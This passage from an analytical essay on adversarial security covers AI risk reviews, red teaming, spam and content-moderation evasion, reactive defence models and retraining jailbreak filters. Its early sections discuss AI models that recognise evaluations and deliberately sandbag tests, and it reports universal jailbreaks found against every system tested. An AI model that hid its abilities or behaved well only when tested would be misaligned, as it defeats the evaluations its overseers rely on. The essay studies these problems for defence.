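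METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

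Their review was itself limited, because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks models may recognise evaluations more often than researchers believe, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. In March, METR (2026) had raised a similar concern about an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with the company about how sensitive its alignment tests were, given that the model might know it was being tested.

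How much a pass proves depends heavily on the test's sensitivity. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and that a model without one always passes the test. If the test catches the problem 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If the test catches it only 20% of the time, because the model usually recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%.

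Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training made it trustworthy or just taught it to do well on them.

METR's reason for thinking the risk was low avoids part of this problem, because it concerns the models' abilities rather than their goals. But models can deliberately underperform on tests of ability (sandbagging), and Anthropic's report lists as a limitation the possibility that hidden abilities are stronger than expected. METR's reason will also become weaker as models improve, even if every test continues to find no problem.

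### Whether red teaming is for show

Some critics think that much AI red teaming provides reassurance rather than evidence. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed published exercises and research papers and found little agreement on what counts as red teaming. The exercises had different and often vague purposes, and they varied in what the testers attacked, what resources the testers had, and how the results were used. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but conclude that presenting it as an answer to every risk of AI comes close to "security theater".

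The *Hackers' Almanack*, published in 2025 by the organisers of the DEF CON hacker conference, made a related complaint after a public red-teaming event. Sven Cattell, who founded the conference's AI Village, argued that the public can't properly red team a model when the documentation of its intended behaviour is so fragmented. Without a clear account of that behaviour, nobody can tell whether a strange answer is a flaw.

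The numbers from such exercises can also mislead. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that an attack success rate measured in one session may not recur in the next, and that comparing rates across applications is unsafe if the test inputs suit one better than another. A test may also reward the wrong behavior. Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would score well on a test that counts refusals but fail to direct anyone in crisis to help.

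These criticisms are strongest when a red team's result is used to certify that a system is secure, and weaker if the team reports how much work it took to break in. Irvine holds that testing can never prove that a system contains no trap doors, but still thinks it worthwhile to make breaking in take more work. Amateurs then look elsewhere for amusement, and organised adversaries may find it cheaper to bribe or recruit someone.

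The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But for requests related to biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A developer who wanted to know whether safeguards were improving would learn far more from that roughly fortyfold difference than from the fact that both models failed.

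Seven hours is only one team's search time, and search times vary, partly through luck. Suppose a team is equally likely to succeed in any minute it spends searching, and needs seven hours on average. It has a 13% chance of succeeding within the first hour. If ten such teams work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in that hour is 76%.

The figure also measures the cost of finding a jailbreak, not of using one that somebody else has shared.

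## Content moderation against people who change their methods

Content moderation means finding posts and messages that a platform forbids and removing or hiding them. Some people who send forbidden material study the filters and change what they send to get past them. Email spammers were already doing this in the early 2000s.

### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter used naive Bayes, the standard method at the time. It learns from old emails how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, and gives the word a score:

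score(word) = ln [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail scores about +2.3, and one ten times as common in legitimate mail scores about −2.3. The filter adds up the scores of the words in an email and blocks it if the total is above a threshold. If a spam email is 6 points over, the spammer can get it through by adding three words that score −2.3 each, without changing the sales pitch.

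Dalvi and colleagues gave the spammer 20 points for each spam email that got through and deducted 1 point for each word added or replaced. The spammer looks for the fewest word changes that will get an email past the filter, and leaves the email unchanged if it would need more than 20.

A spam filter can account for the changes spammers make to avoid detection. When an email looks legitimate, the improved filter works out which spam emails the spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probability towards the email being spam. Dalvi and colleagues tested this filter and the original on 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails.

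| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The anticipating filter also blocked slightly fewer legitimate emails. Spammers rarely send spam unaltered, so an email that openly looks like spam is more likely to be legitimate.

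These results assume that the two sides know each other's costs, and that the spammer knows everything about the ordinary filter but doesn't expect the improved one. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic. But they also found efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough about simple filters to defeat them, so a spammer may not need it.

When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds with the spammer adding words, it never settled. The spammer's favourite innocent words became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as innocent and the spammer dropped them. Once the words were rare in spam again, the spammer went back to them.

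### The cycle at Facebook

*Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes a similar cycle on a much larger scale. By March 2011 their system was making 25 billion checks a day on what Facebook's users read and wrote. They divide the contest with an attacker into four repeating phases.

| Phase | What is happening | What Facebook tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Facebook hasn't noticed the attack | Shorten the phase with user reports and anomaly detection |
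| Detect | Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response | Shorten it by building new filters quickly |
| Defence | The response works and the attacker hasn't noticed | Lengthen it by hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker is looking for a way around the response | Lengthen it by relying on things that are expensive to change |

The main example is phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away their passwords. Early phishers on Facebook sent messages with predictable subject lines, which were easy to filter. When the phishers disguised the text, Facebook began to use reports from recipients and the network addresses the messages came from. Rewording a message takes almost no effort, but to change addresses the phishers had to obtain networks of hijacked computers.

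Stein and colleagues cared more about speed than accuracy. They would rather have a filter with a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If the rate applies to everyone affected, the quick filter makes 20 mistakes and the slower one makes 1,000. The attack may also have changed by tomorrow, which would make the examples used to train the slower filter less relevant. Engineers who spend the day perfecting one filter also aren't working on other attacks.

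Blocking an attacker can also reveal that the attack was detected. A phisher who sees an error message knows at once to try something else. Facebook could therefore let a suspected phishing account see its own messages as usual while hiding them from everyone else, including the intended victim.

### Recognising something new

Platforms combine several methods of detection, which differ a great deal in how they cope with an item that nobody has seen before.

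A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. Once moderators forbid an image, the platform adds its fingerprint to a list and checks every upload against that list. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look similar. Two images match if their perceptual hashes differ in at most *t* places.

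Raising *t* catches more altered copies but also more innocent images. Suppose fingerprints are 64 binary digits long, and unrelated images have unrelated fingerprints. About one unrelated pair in 100 million will match by accident when *t* is 10, compared with about one in 540 when *t* is 20. At 20, a list of several thousand fingerprints would flag almost every upload. At any setting, an image that isn't a version of something on the list can match only by accident.

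A classifier trained on labelled examples can flag a new image or video that resembles them. It does worst with rare kinds of material, because there are few examples to train it on.

Moderators can give a language model the written policy and a post, and it judges whether the post breaks the policy. If a new kind of offence appears, the platform can reword the policy the same day instead of collecting thousands of examples. The model may still not understand what a post refers to, and a determined user can keep rewording the post until it passes. Running a model on everything is also expensive. Facebook's system in 2011 handled up to 650,000 checks a second, so a model that took one second per check would have had to run up to 650,000 checks at once.

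Human reviewers can recognise something unprecedented and look up its context, but no platform has enough of them. According to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers and millions of live broadcasts a day. If there were three million broadcasts averaging ten minutes each, every reviewer would have had to watch 33 hours of video a day. Platforms therefore use automatic systems and user reports to decide what reviewers see first.

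### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views. None of those viewers reported it, and Facebook's classifiers didn't flag it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, but it already had about 4,000 views.

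Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, explained that a classifier needs many thousands of examples and that videos like this one are rare. They also look like video games, so if the system flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers might miss the real attack among them, which is the base-rate problem again.

Before the Christchurch attack, Facebook had recently begun prioritizing user reports about broadcasts that had just ended, but only when the user reported a suicide. The first person to report the Christchurch video chose a different reason, so the report went through a different procedure. Facebook had prepared for an emergency it knew well, and the same preparation could have helped with this one if the category had been broader.

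Before Facebook knew about the video, someone on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy. Facebook fingerprinted the original to find other copies automatically. Sonderby (2019) reports in *Update on New Zealand* that Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, blocking more than 1.2 million at upload and taking down the other 300,000 or so after they had appeared.

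Facebook therefore stopped about 80% of the copies it caught before they appeared. Its true success rate was lower, because that figure leaves out copies Facebook never found. The 1.5 million is also a count of copies rather than uploaders, and some people uploaded the video repeatedly.

Rosen attributes the 300,000 mainly to the number of different versions. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions, and Pacific Media Watch reported that Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, later put the number of edited versions at 900. One group of users worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat detection. Many others changed the video unintentionally, for example by filming a television with a phone and sending the clip to a friend. Facebook turned to an experimental system that compared soundtracks to find copies that looked too different to match.

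The 1.5 million copies came in 800 versions, so each version had nearly 1,900 copies on average. This is probably why fingerprints worked as well as they did, since finding one copy of a version let Facebook block the rest automatically. Facebook also shared fingerprints of more than 800 videos with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that keeps a common database.

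Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (2020) identified eight copies on Facebook a year after the attack, all apparently there since shortly after it happened. Some were altered. Two were behind a notice warning of violent content, so Facebook had apparently recognised that they were violent but had not identified them as copies.

Stopping a broadcast quickly doesn't necessarily stop copies from spreading. In May 2022 a gunman killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, while streaming on Twitch, which ended the stream within two minutes of the first shots. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported in *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) that at most 28 people watched the stream, but millions later saw footage of the attack.

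Ofcom compares this with shootings in Memphis that September, which the gunman partly broadcast on Facebook. GIFCT activated the same emergency procedure both times, but the Buffalo footage spread much further. Ofcom thinks that was because a small, dedicated group promoted it for ideological reasons, and that the industry's response explains very little of the difference. Two cases aren't enough to establish this, and they don't show how far either video would have spread with no response.

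In May 2026, two gunmen who attacked the Islamic Center of San Diego showed the attack to others on private video calls. At least three people watched and one recorded it, according to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*. A recording later reached public websites. Systems that scan public broadcasts for violence could not have stopped the private calls, so platforms had to deal with the copies. GIFCT (2026) reported that its members added about 110 visually distinct items to the shared database in under two days. That is far fewer than after Christchurch, perhaps because fewer people shared the footage or because each fingerprint now covers more variations.

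### Coded language

Text is even easier to change than video. People can evade a filter by replacing a forbidden word with one that their readers will understand but the filter doesn't block. For example, some TikTok users write "unalive" instead of "kill".

Dalvi and colleagues' experiment with synonyms is a simple version of this. Even the filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes did worse against replaced words than against added ones, although the spammer had to choose replacements from a dictionary that the filter could also use. Moderators have no such list for a code that a group of users has just made up.

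Once moderators learn a code word, they often can't simply ban it. If drug dealers start calling their product "lamps", nearly all posts about lamps will still be innocent. The platform needs further evidence, such as how new the account is or how many other users have reported it.

This kind of evidence helps against spammers and dealers, who have to reach many strangers. It helps less with hate speech, where the offence is in the meaning of the words and the person posting it may have an ordinary account with ordinary friends. Language models should be better than older filters at catching it because they can use the surrounding conversation. Moderators can also add a new code word to the policy as soon as someone explains it, but until then the platform depends on users who know the code and are willing to report it.

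People also use coded language for innocent reasons. Someone who writes "unalive" may be talking about a friend's suicide and worrying that the filter will hide the post. If moderators treat the code word as a sign of guilt, they punish that person for trying to avoid the filter's mistakes.

### Images that are on no list

Fingerprints are an important defence against images of child sexual abuse, which people often copy and share for years. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, employs analysts who assess such images and add their fingerprints to a list. According to the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*, it added 317,101 new images and videos that year.

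Every image whose fingerprint is on the list was once missing from it, so the delay between an image's appearance and its fingerprinting is an old problem. AI image generators make it worse because a person can now produce an image that matches nothing on the list instead of passing on one that does. Adding the new image's fingerprint stops further copies of it but doesn't stop the next generated image.

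*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up 14% on the year before. The number of videos rose much faster, from 13 to 3,443, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. AI-generated videos made up about 5% of all the criminal videos the IWF assessed that year.

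If those figures use the same categories, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third in 2025. The IWF then assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That is about 2.8 times the previous year's rate. All these figures count what analysts found and judged illegal, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked. IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) says that AI-generated material is still a relatively small proportion of all reports.

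A classifier can flag an abuse image that isn't on any list. But possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so few organisations can lawfully hold the examples needed to train and test one. Governments can also try to stop people from making the images. The UK has made it illegal to adapt an AI model to produce them, and the IWF wants laws requiring developers to build safer models. Such laws may do little about models that people have already downloaded.

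The law also limits where platforms can look. In the EU, companies that scan private messages for abuse material rely on a temporary exemption from privacy rules. The exemption lapsed in April 2026, and the EU restored it in July. The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028, according to IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety*. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* explains that when members voted in March for an extension, they wanted it to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Bianco's remark that a blue team can't cheat applies to decoys on a company's own network, but not to a platform handling other people's private messages.

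### How far moderation resembles network security

A single intrusion may be enough to ruin a company's network, but nobody expects a spam filter to be perfect. The Next Web's *Facebook's cyber security system checks 650,000 actions every second* reported as a success that Facebook's system had cut spam to less than 4% of messages, affecting less than 0.5% of users. Dalvi and colleagues counted a missed spam email as a small loss and a blocked legitimate one as 10 to 1,000 times worse.

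Removing a massacre video is closer to a weakest-link problem, because anyone who finds one surviving copy can upload it again. In its *Digital Threat Report*, the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation, traced at least 15,000 videos and excerpts from the Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo attacks across more than 20 platforms. Facebook could delete every copy it has and still face new uploads from people who found the video elsewhere.

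The number of copies still matters, because much of the harm from a massacre video depends on how many people see it, whereas a thief who copies a payroll database once has all of it. Eight copies of the video on Facebook after a year are a failure, but a much smaller one than 300,000 in a day.

Many people who break a platform's rules aren't trying to beat the filter. Stein and colleagues describe real users who annoy others without realising it, such as by sending friend requests to strangers. Explaining to these users how the site worked made a substantial difference, though it would be unlikely to work on a phisher. Chain letters on Facebook sometimes grew to between 1% and 5% of all communication within minutes. Approximate text matching worked well against them, largely because the people passing them on didn't try to disguise them. For offences like these, a filter's performance on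 last month's examples is a reasonable guide to its performance next month, and a test against adaptive attackers would make the filter look worse than it is.

People also disagree about what counts as an offence. The owner of a payroll database can say exactly who may read it, but Stein and colleagues found it hard to define spam for a worldwide audience, because a message from a stranger may be normal in one culture and unwelcome in another. Facebook banned the Christchurch video even in news reports and in posts condemning the attack, but another platform might reasonably have allowed those.

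Better detection can't settle disagreements about what the rules should be. In 2026 an Australian inquiry asked Google about a YouTube video that falsely suggested a wounded survivor of a massacre in Sydney was an actor. Associated Press' *YouTube defends video that falsely claims Sydney massacre survivor is 'crisis actor'* (2026) reports that managers at "quite senior levels" had reviewed the decision to keep the video online. The lawyer leading the inquiry's evidence said this showed a "really serious deficiency" in YouTube's rules on hate speech. A red team couldn't say whether the video was a successful attack until somebody decided what those rules should prohibit.

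It is sometimes unclear whether a platform has left a video up by mistake or by choice. In June 2023, a New Zealander reported a copy of the Christchurch video on Twitter, and the company replied that the account hadn't broken its safety policies. The video was illegal in New Zealand. More than 1,000 accounts had viewed it by the time Twitter removed it, after a newspaper and a government department got involved, according to NZ Herald's *Christchurch mosque attack video appears on Twitter*.

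Platforms also owe their users an explanation of their rules and removals, which a company doesn't owe to someone who breaks into its network. Ofcom says that users need clear and accessible terms of service to know what they may share. But evaders learn the limits from published rules, and a user who gets a detailed reason for a post's removal can work out what to change.

A platform can reduce this conflict by publishing its rules and keeping the details of detection private. It can tell a user that it removed a post for selling drugs without saying which word or pattern it detected. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well if the private details are easy to replace, like a key.

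People can learn how a filter works from which posts get through, even without an explanation. If a filter blocks every post that scores above a threshold, and the threshold is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, a person who can choose the score of each test post needs only about ten posts to find it, because each result rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

Facebook's practice of hiding messages without telling the sender makes it harder for spammers to test its filter, but it is unfair to people whom the filter flags by mistake. If a platform silently hides the messages of 10,000 accounts and is wrong about 2% of them, 200 people don't know that their friends can't see their messages, so they don't know to appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act partly addresses this by requiring platforms to give users a specific reason when they restrict a post, except for deceptive, high-volume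 commercial content. Platforms can therefore still hide their methods from spammers, but a user mistaken for a spammer may also get no explanation.

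## Preparing for unseen attacks or responding quickly to seen ones

Facebook's engineers preferred to deploy a rough filter quickly rather than a better one later. Writers who invoke the defender's dilemma usually advise the opposite, that defenders must anticipate attacks they have not yet seen. But a defender who prepares for every possible attack spends resources guarding against many that never come.

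### Learning from each attack

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, asked when a defender who only reacts can do as well as one who plans ahead. They model a system as a map of places joined by routes. An attacker starts outside, follows a path and collects a reward at each place along it. The defender divides a fixed budget *B* among the routes, and an attack *a* then costs the attacker

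cost(*a*, *d*) = Σ *d*(*e*) / *w*(*e*), summed over every route *e* in *a*

Here *d*(*e*) is what the defender spends on route *e*, and *w*(*e*) is the size of the route's attack surface. Barth and colleagues compare defending a route to bricking up a hallway, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. Spending makes a route more expensive to use but never closes it. The attacker's profit is the rewards minus the cost of the attack.

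In each round, the defender divides the budget among the routes, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then learns the path. The defender doesn't need to know the rewards. After each attack, the defender multiplies the budget share of every route the attacker used by *β*^(−1/*w*(*e*)), where *β* is between 0 and 1, and then scales all the shares so they add up to 100%. If *w* is 1 and *β* is 1/2, an attacked route's share doubles before the scaling.

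Suppose the office building has three doors. One leads to the payroll office, where a burglar can take $60,000 each time, one to a workshop worth $30,000, and one to an empty cupboard. The owner has $90,000 a round to spend on guarding them and doesn't know what the burglar wants. Each dollar spent on a door adds a dollar to the burglar's cost.

| Round | Spent on payroll door | Spent on workshop door | Spent on cupboard door | Burglar chooses | Burglar's profit |
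|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | Payroll | $30,000 |
| 2 | $45,000 | $22,500 | $22,500 | Payroll | $15,000 |
| 3 | $60,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | Workshop | $15,000 |

In the fourth round the owner spends about $51,400, $25,700 and $12,900, and the burglar can make at most $8,600. An owner who knew the rewards from the start would have spent $60,000 on the payroll door and $30,000 on the workshop, leaving the burglar no profit. But an owner who planned ahead without knowing the rewards would have had no reason to favour any door, and the burglar would have made $30,000 every round.

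Barth and colleagues prove a limit on how much the learner can lose by not knowing. Let *N* be the number of routes, *T* the number of rounds and *d*\* any fixed plan, including the best one that someone could pick with full knowledge of the attacks. If the defender knows the routes (though not the rewards) and sets *β* to 1/(1 + √(2 ln *N* / *T*)), then

average profit against the learner − average profit against *d*\* ≤ *B* · √(ln *N* / 2*T*) + *B* · ln *N* / *T*

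For the three doors, the bound is about $71,000 after three rounds, which is too large to be useful because it exceeds what the payroll office holds. After 300 rounds it is about $4,200. A second version of the rule starts with no knowledge of the routes and spends only on those an attacker has already used. The difference in average profit still shrinks towards zero, even though each new route is undefended the first time the attacker uses it.

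Overreacting to an attack can be worse than never reacting. If the owner moved the whole $90,000 to whichever door the burglar used last, the burglar would soon alternate between an unguarded workshop and an unguarded payroll office, for an average of $45,000 a round. Barth and colleagues therefore advise security managers to consider all past attacks, giving older ones less weight.

The result limits the attacker's profit but not the owner's loss. A burglar who puts in $60,000 worth of effort to steal a $60,000 payroll makes nothing, but the owner still loses the payroll. Barth and colleagues assume that attackers whose returns fall far enough will look for another target or another occupation, which is plausible for thieves but less so for a foreign intelligence service. The guarantee can also take a long time to apply. By their formula, it would take about 100,000 rounds in this small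 building to ensure that the burglar's return per dollar stays within 10% of the return under the best fixed plan. That is the worst case, and the learner in the example improves much faster.

### Letting the attacker find the weakest link

The owner in that model always spends the same total. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) ask how much a defender should spend before any attack occurs.

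In the example, a company has an asset worth $1 million, which earns 5% a round. There are 25 possible attacks, each with its own defence. The company expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. A successful attack costs the company $25,000. The attacker knows the true costs, picks the cheapest undefended attack, and does not attack if none is profitable. The company has only estimates, and *σ* measures how far off they may be.

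| Uncertainty (*σ*) | Defences bought if the company decides once | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at first if it can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

In the first case, a company must choose its defences once and for all. If it knows what each attack costs and the attacker gains what the company loses, 11 attacks are worth carrying out because they cost $25,000 or less. The company blocks those and the attacker gives up. If the company is slightly unsure of the costs, an attack that looks a little too expensive may be profitable, so a twelfth defence is worth buying.

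When the company is very uncertain, the cheapest attack could be almost anywhere on the list, and a dozen defences would probably leave a profitable one open. The returns that Böhme and Moore report fit a price of $1,000 per defence plus $100 for each pair of defences that have to work together. At those prices, 11 defences cost $16,500 and all 25 cost $55,000, more than twice the loss they would prevent. The company therefore buys none and accepts a $25,000 loss every round.

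A company that can add defences later does better to buy a few, wait to see which attack comes, and block that one. Each successful attack costs it $25,000, but it avoids paying for defences it doesn't need. When *σ* is 1, this company suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, yet its return on security spending is 52.8% instead of 31.2%. Böhme and Moore conclude that some of the breaches in the news may be side effects of a sensible strategy. Waiting is less attractive when defences need a large initial investment, so under moderate uncertainty it is worth buying more of them in advance.

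When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as they had expected. But criminals turned to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then began giving customers devices to check PINs for online payments too.

### When everyone waits

Böhme and Moore count only the company's own costs. They note that a company's sensible decision to spend less on security may leave other people worse off, and that governments might need to step in.

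Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated this problem for ransomware, in which attackers lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The simulation starts with 5,000 companies, 50 criminal groups and 200 insurers. In each round, a company invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever minimises its expected loss. The criminals fund their attacks with earlier ransoms.

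When companies were free to choose, most did nothing in most rounds, and in all 100 runs they eventually lost everything. Requiring each company to spend at least 1% of its resources on security didn't save them, although most of their wealth now went on security instead of ransoms. With a 2% minimum, the companies kept a sizeable part of their wealth and spent less on security in total than they had at 1%. By about the tenth round, the average company could stop more than 70% of attacks. The criminals had not yet had time to grow rich, so they stopped attacking because they could no longer afford to. Higher minimums worked too but wasted money. Compulsory insurance made almost no difference.

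Leaving the choice to each company led to a bad outcome, even though every company calculated correctly. Criminals made enough money from attacking weak companies to attack strong ones too, and no company could prevent this by itself.

The 2% figure is not a good guide to policy, however. Hastings and Sethumadhavan don't claim that their model is strictly realistic, and in its basic form wealth can change hands but nobody creates any. When they let companies grow by 1% or more a round, growth outpaced the ransoms even though security fell to nothing. A round is roughly a year, since they based attack rates and security spending on yearly figures, and many real companies grow by more than 1% a year. The simulation supports investing before an attack, but the attack it modeled was ordinary ransomware, which every company already knew about.

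### Where waiting fails

A rough formula shows what a reactive defender depends on:

harm before the response takes effect ≈ attacks per day × (days to notice + days to repair) × harm per attack

Ten attacks a day that each do $1,000 of damage will cost a defender $20,000 if it takes one day to notice them and another to make the repair. If noticing takes 312 days, the average time that the zero-days studied by Bilge and Dumitras were in use before disclosure, the cost is about $3.1 million. If a single attack costs $50 million, even an immediate repair comes too late to prevent the loss.

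Barth and colleagues acknowledge this last case. Their rule improves from one round to the next, but a catastrophe may prevent any further rounds. The company in Böhme and Moore's model can afford to learn from a $25,000 loss because it earns $50,000 a round.

Hidden attacks cause a different problem, because both models assume that the defender sees what the attacker did. When Karger and Schell planted their trap doors in Multics, they also erased the evidence and altered the date and time of each file's last change, which made up most of the system's audit record. They warn that a professional who has practised elsewhere may give an intrusion detector only one anomaly to notice, and that the detector must raise the alarm before the intruder deletes it. Learning only from visible attacks can even make matters worse. If a spy uses the workshop door without leaving a trace while a clumsy burglar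 keeps trying the payroll office, the learning rule takes money away from the workshop door.

Repair can also be slow. Barth and colleagues assume that the defender can move money and staff at no cost. This is reasonable for a team switching from firewalls to databases, but not when the flaw is in a processor or in an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Preparing without predicting the attack

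A defender can prepare for an unseen attack without guessing what it will be. One way is to remove a whole class of flaws, as Anderson suggested a new compiler might do for stack overflows.

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker may be able to use it to take control. Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems, and they credit the system's design. Multics programmers wrote in PL/I, a language that requires a maximum length for every piece of text and cuts off or pads whatever doesn't fit. Later systems used C, in which a program finds the end of a text by searching for a marker.

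The hardware also helped. Multics marked memory that held data so that the processor would not run it as instructions. A program that ran off the end of a memory segment nearly always caused an error instead of reaching the next segment. The stack, which records where each routine should return when it finishes, grew in a direction that made overflows spill into unused space instead of over the return address. Overflows were still possible, but these features made them rare and hard to exploit without anyone having to find the individual bugs.

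Google has more recent figures for Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, from more than 70% in 2019. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's 5 million or so lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code.

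One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had much longer to search the old code. But even if the Rust code actually had 50 flaws, its flaw density would be a hundredth of the old code's. Switching to Rust didn't slow the programmers down. Google undid medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and reviewers spent about 25% less time on Rust code.

Old code is harder to deal with. A phone's modem runs tens of megabytes of software, mostly in C and C++. Jacobs's *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* reports that Google's researchers had catalogued more than two dozen vulnerabilities in the Exynos modems that Pixel phones used, and that patching them left the underlying risk unchanged. Rewriting everything was unrealistic, so Google replaced one exposed part, the code that reads replies when the phone looks up an Internet address. BGR's *Your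 Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* reports that Google announced the change in April 2026. An attacker can still look for memory errors in the rest of the modem's code.

Removing a class of flaw also depends on the tools meant to remove it. About 4% of Android's Rust sits in blocks marked "unsafe", which allow operations the compiler can't check. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers found memory-safety bugs in Rust's own core and standard libraries, including some that ordinary "safe" code could trigger. And more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities are now unrelated to memory safety.

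Defenders can also limit what a flaw lets an attacker do. The one Rust vulnerability Vander Stoep describes was a buffer overflow in image-reading code. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, puts inaccessible regions around large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have crashed the program instead of corrupting memory. Scudo's designers didn't need to know about this bug to protect against it. The crashes also helped Google find the bug, but the crash reports didn't make clear that an overflow was responsible, which slowed the response. Google fixed the bug before any public release.

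Containment works only where the defender has put a barrier. For example, the protections in a phone's main operating system may not reach an attacker who takes over the phone's modem. In Barth and colleagues' model, the best place for barriers depends on where the valuables are. If only one place is worth reaching, the best fixed plan spends the whole budget on the narrowest boundary around it. If a company's web server is worth something and the database behind it is worth more, the defender should protect both.

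The most ambitious preparation is to prove mathematically that a program obeys a security rule. Such a formal proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including those nobody has thought of. Karger and Schell concluded in their original evaluation that Multics' builders would have to restructure it around a security kernel, a core small enough to verify, before it could withstand determined professional attackers. Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force began designing one, but in August 1976 the Air Force ordered its part of the work to stop.

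Size is a large part of the difficulty. The most privileged part of Multics took up about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which people then considered very large. By 2002, a single Linux security module and its example policy took up about 1,767 kilobytes, not counting the rest of the kernel.

A proof also doesn't cover anything outside its assumptions. Proving the source code correct doesn't rule out a trap door that a compiler inserts, so the US government's highest security rating required developers to build new versions with a compiler kept under strict control. Proving that only authorised clerks can open the payroll file doesn't stop one of them from selling a copy.

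### Retraining an AI filter on the first examples

Developers of language models can't yet eliminate all jailbreaks, and they have no proof that everything a model might write is safe. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears.

They tested this with six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each with a filter that checks what users send. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then wrote about 1,000 variations per strategy, and the researchers retrained the filter on those and on harmless requests. This cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of attacks using altered versions the defender had not seen by 93.6%. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

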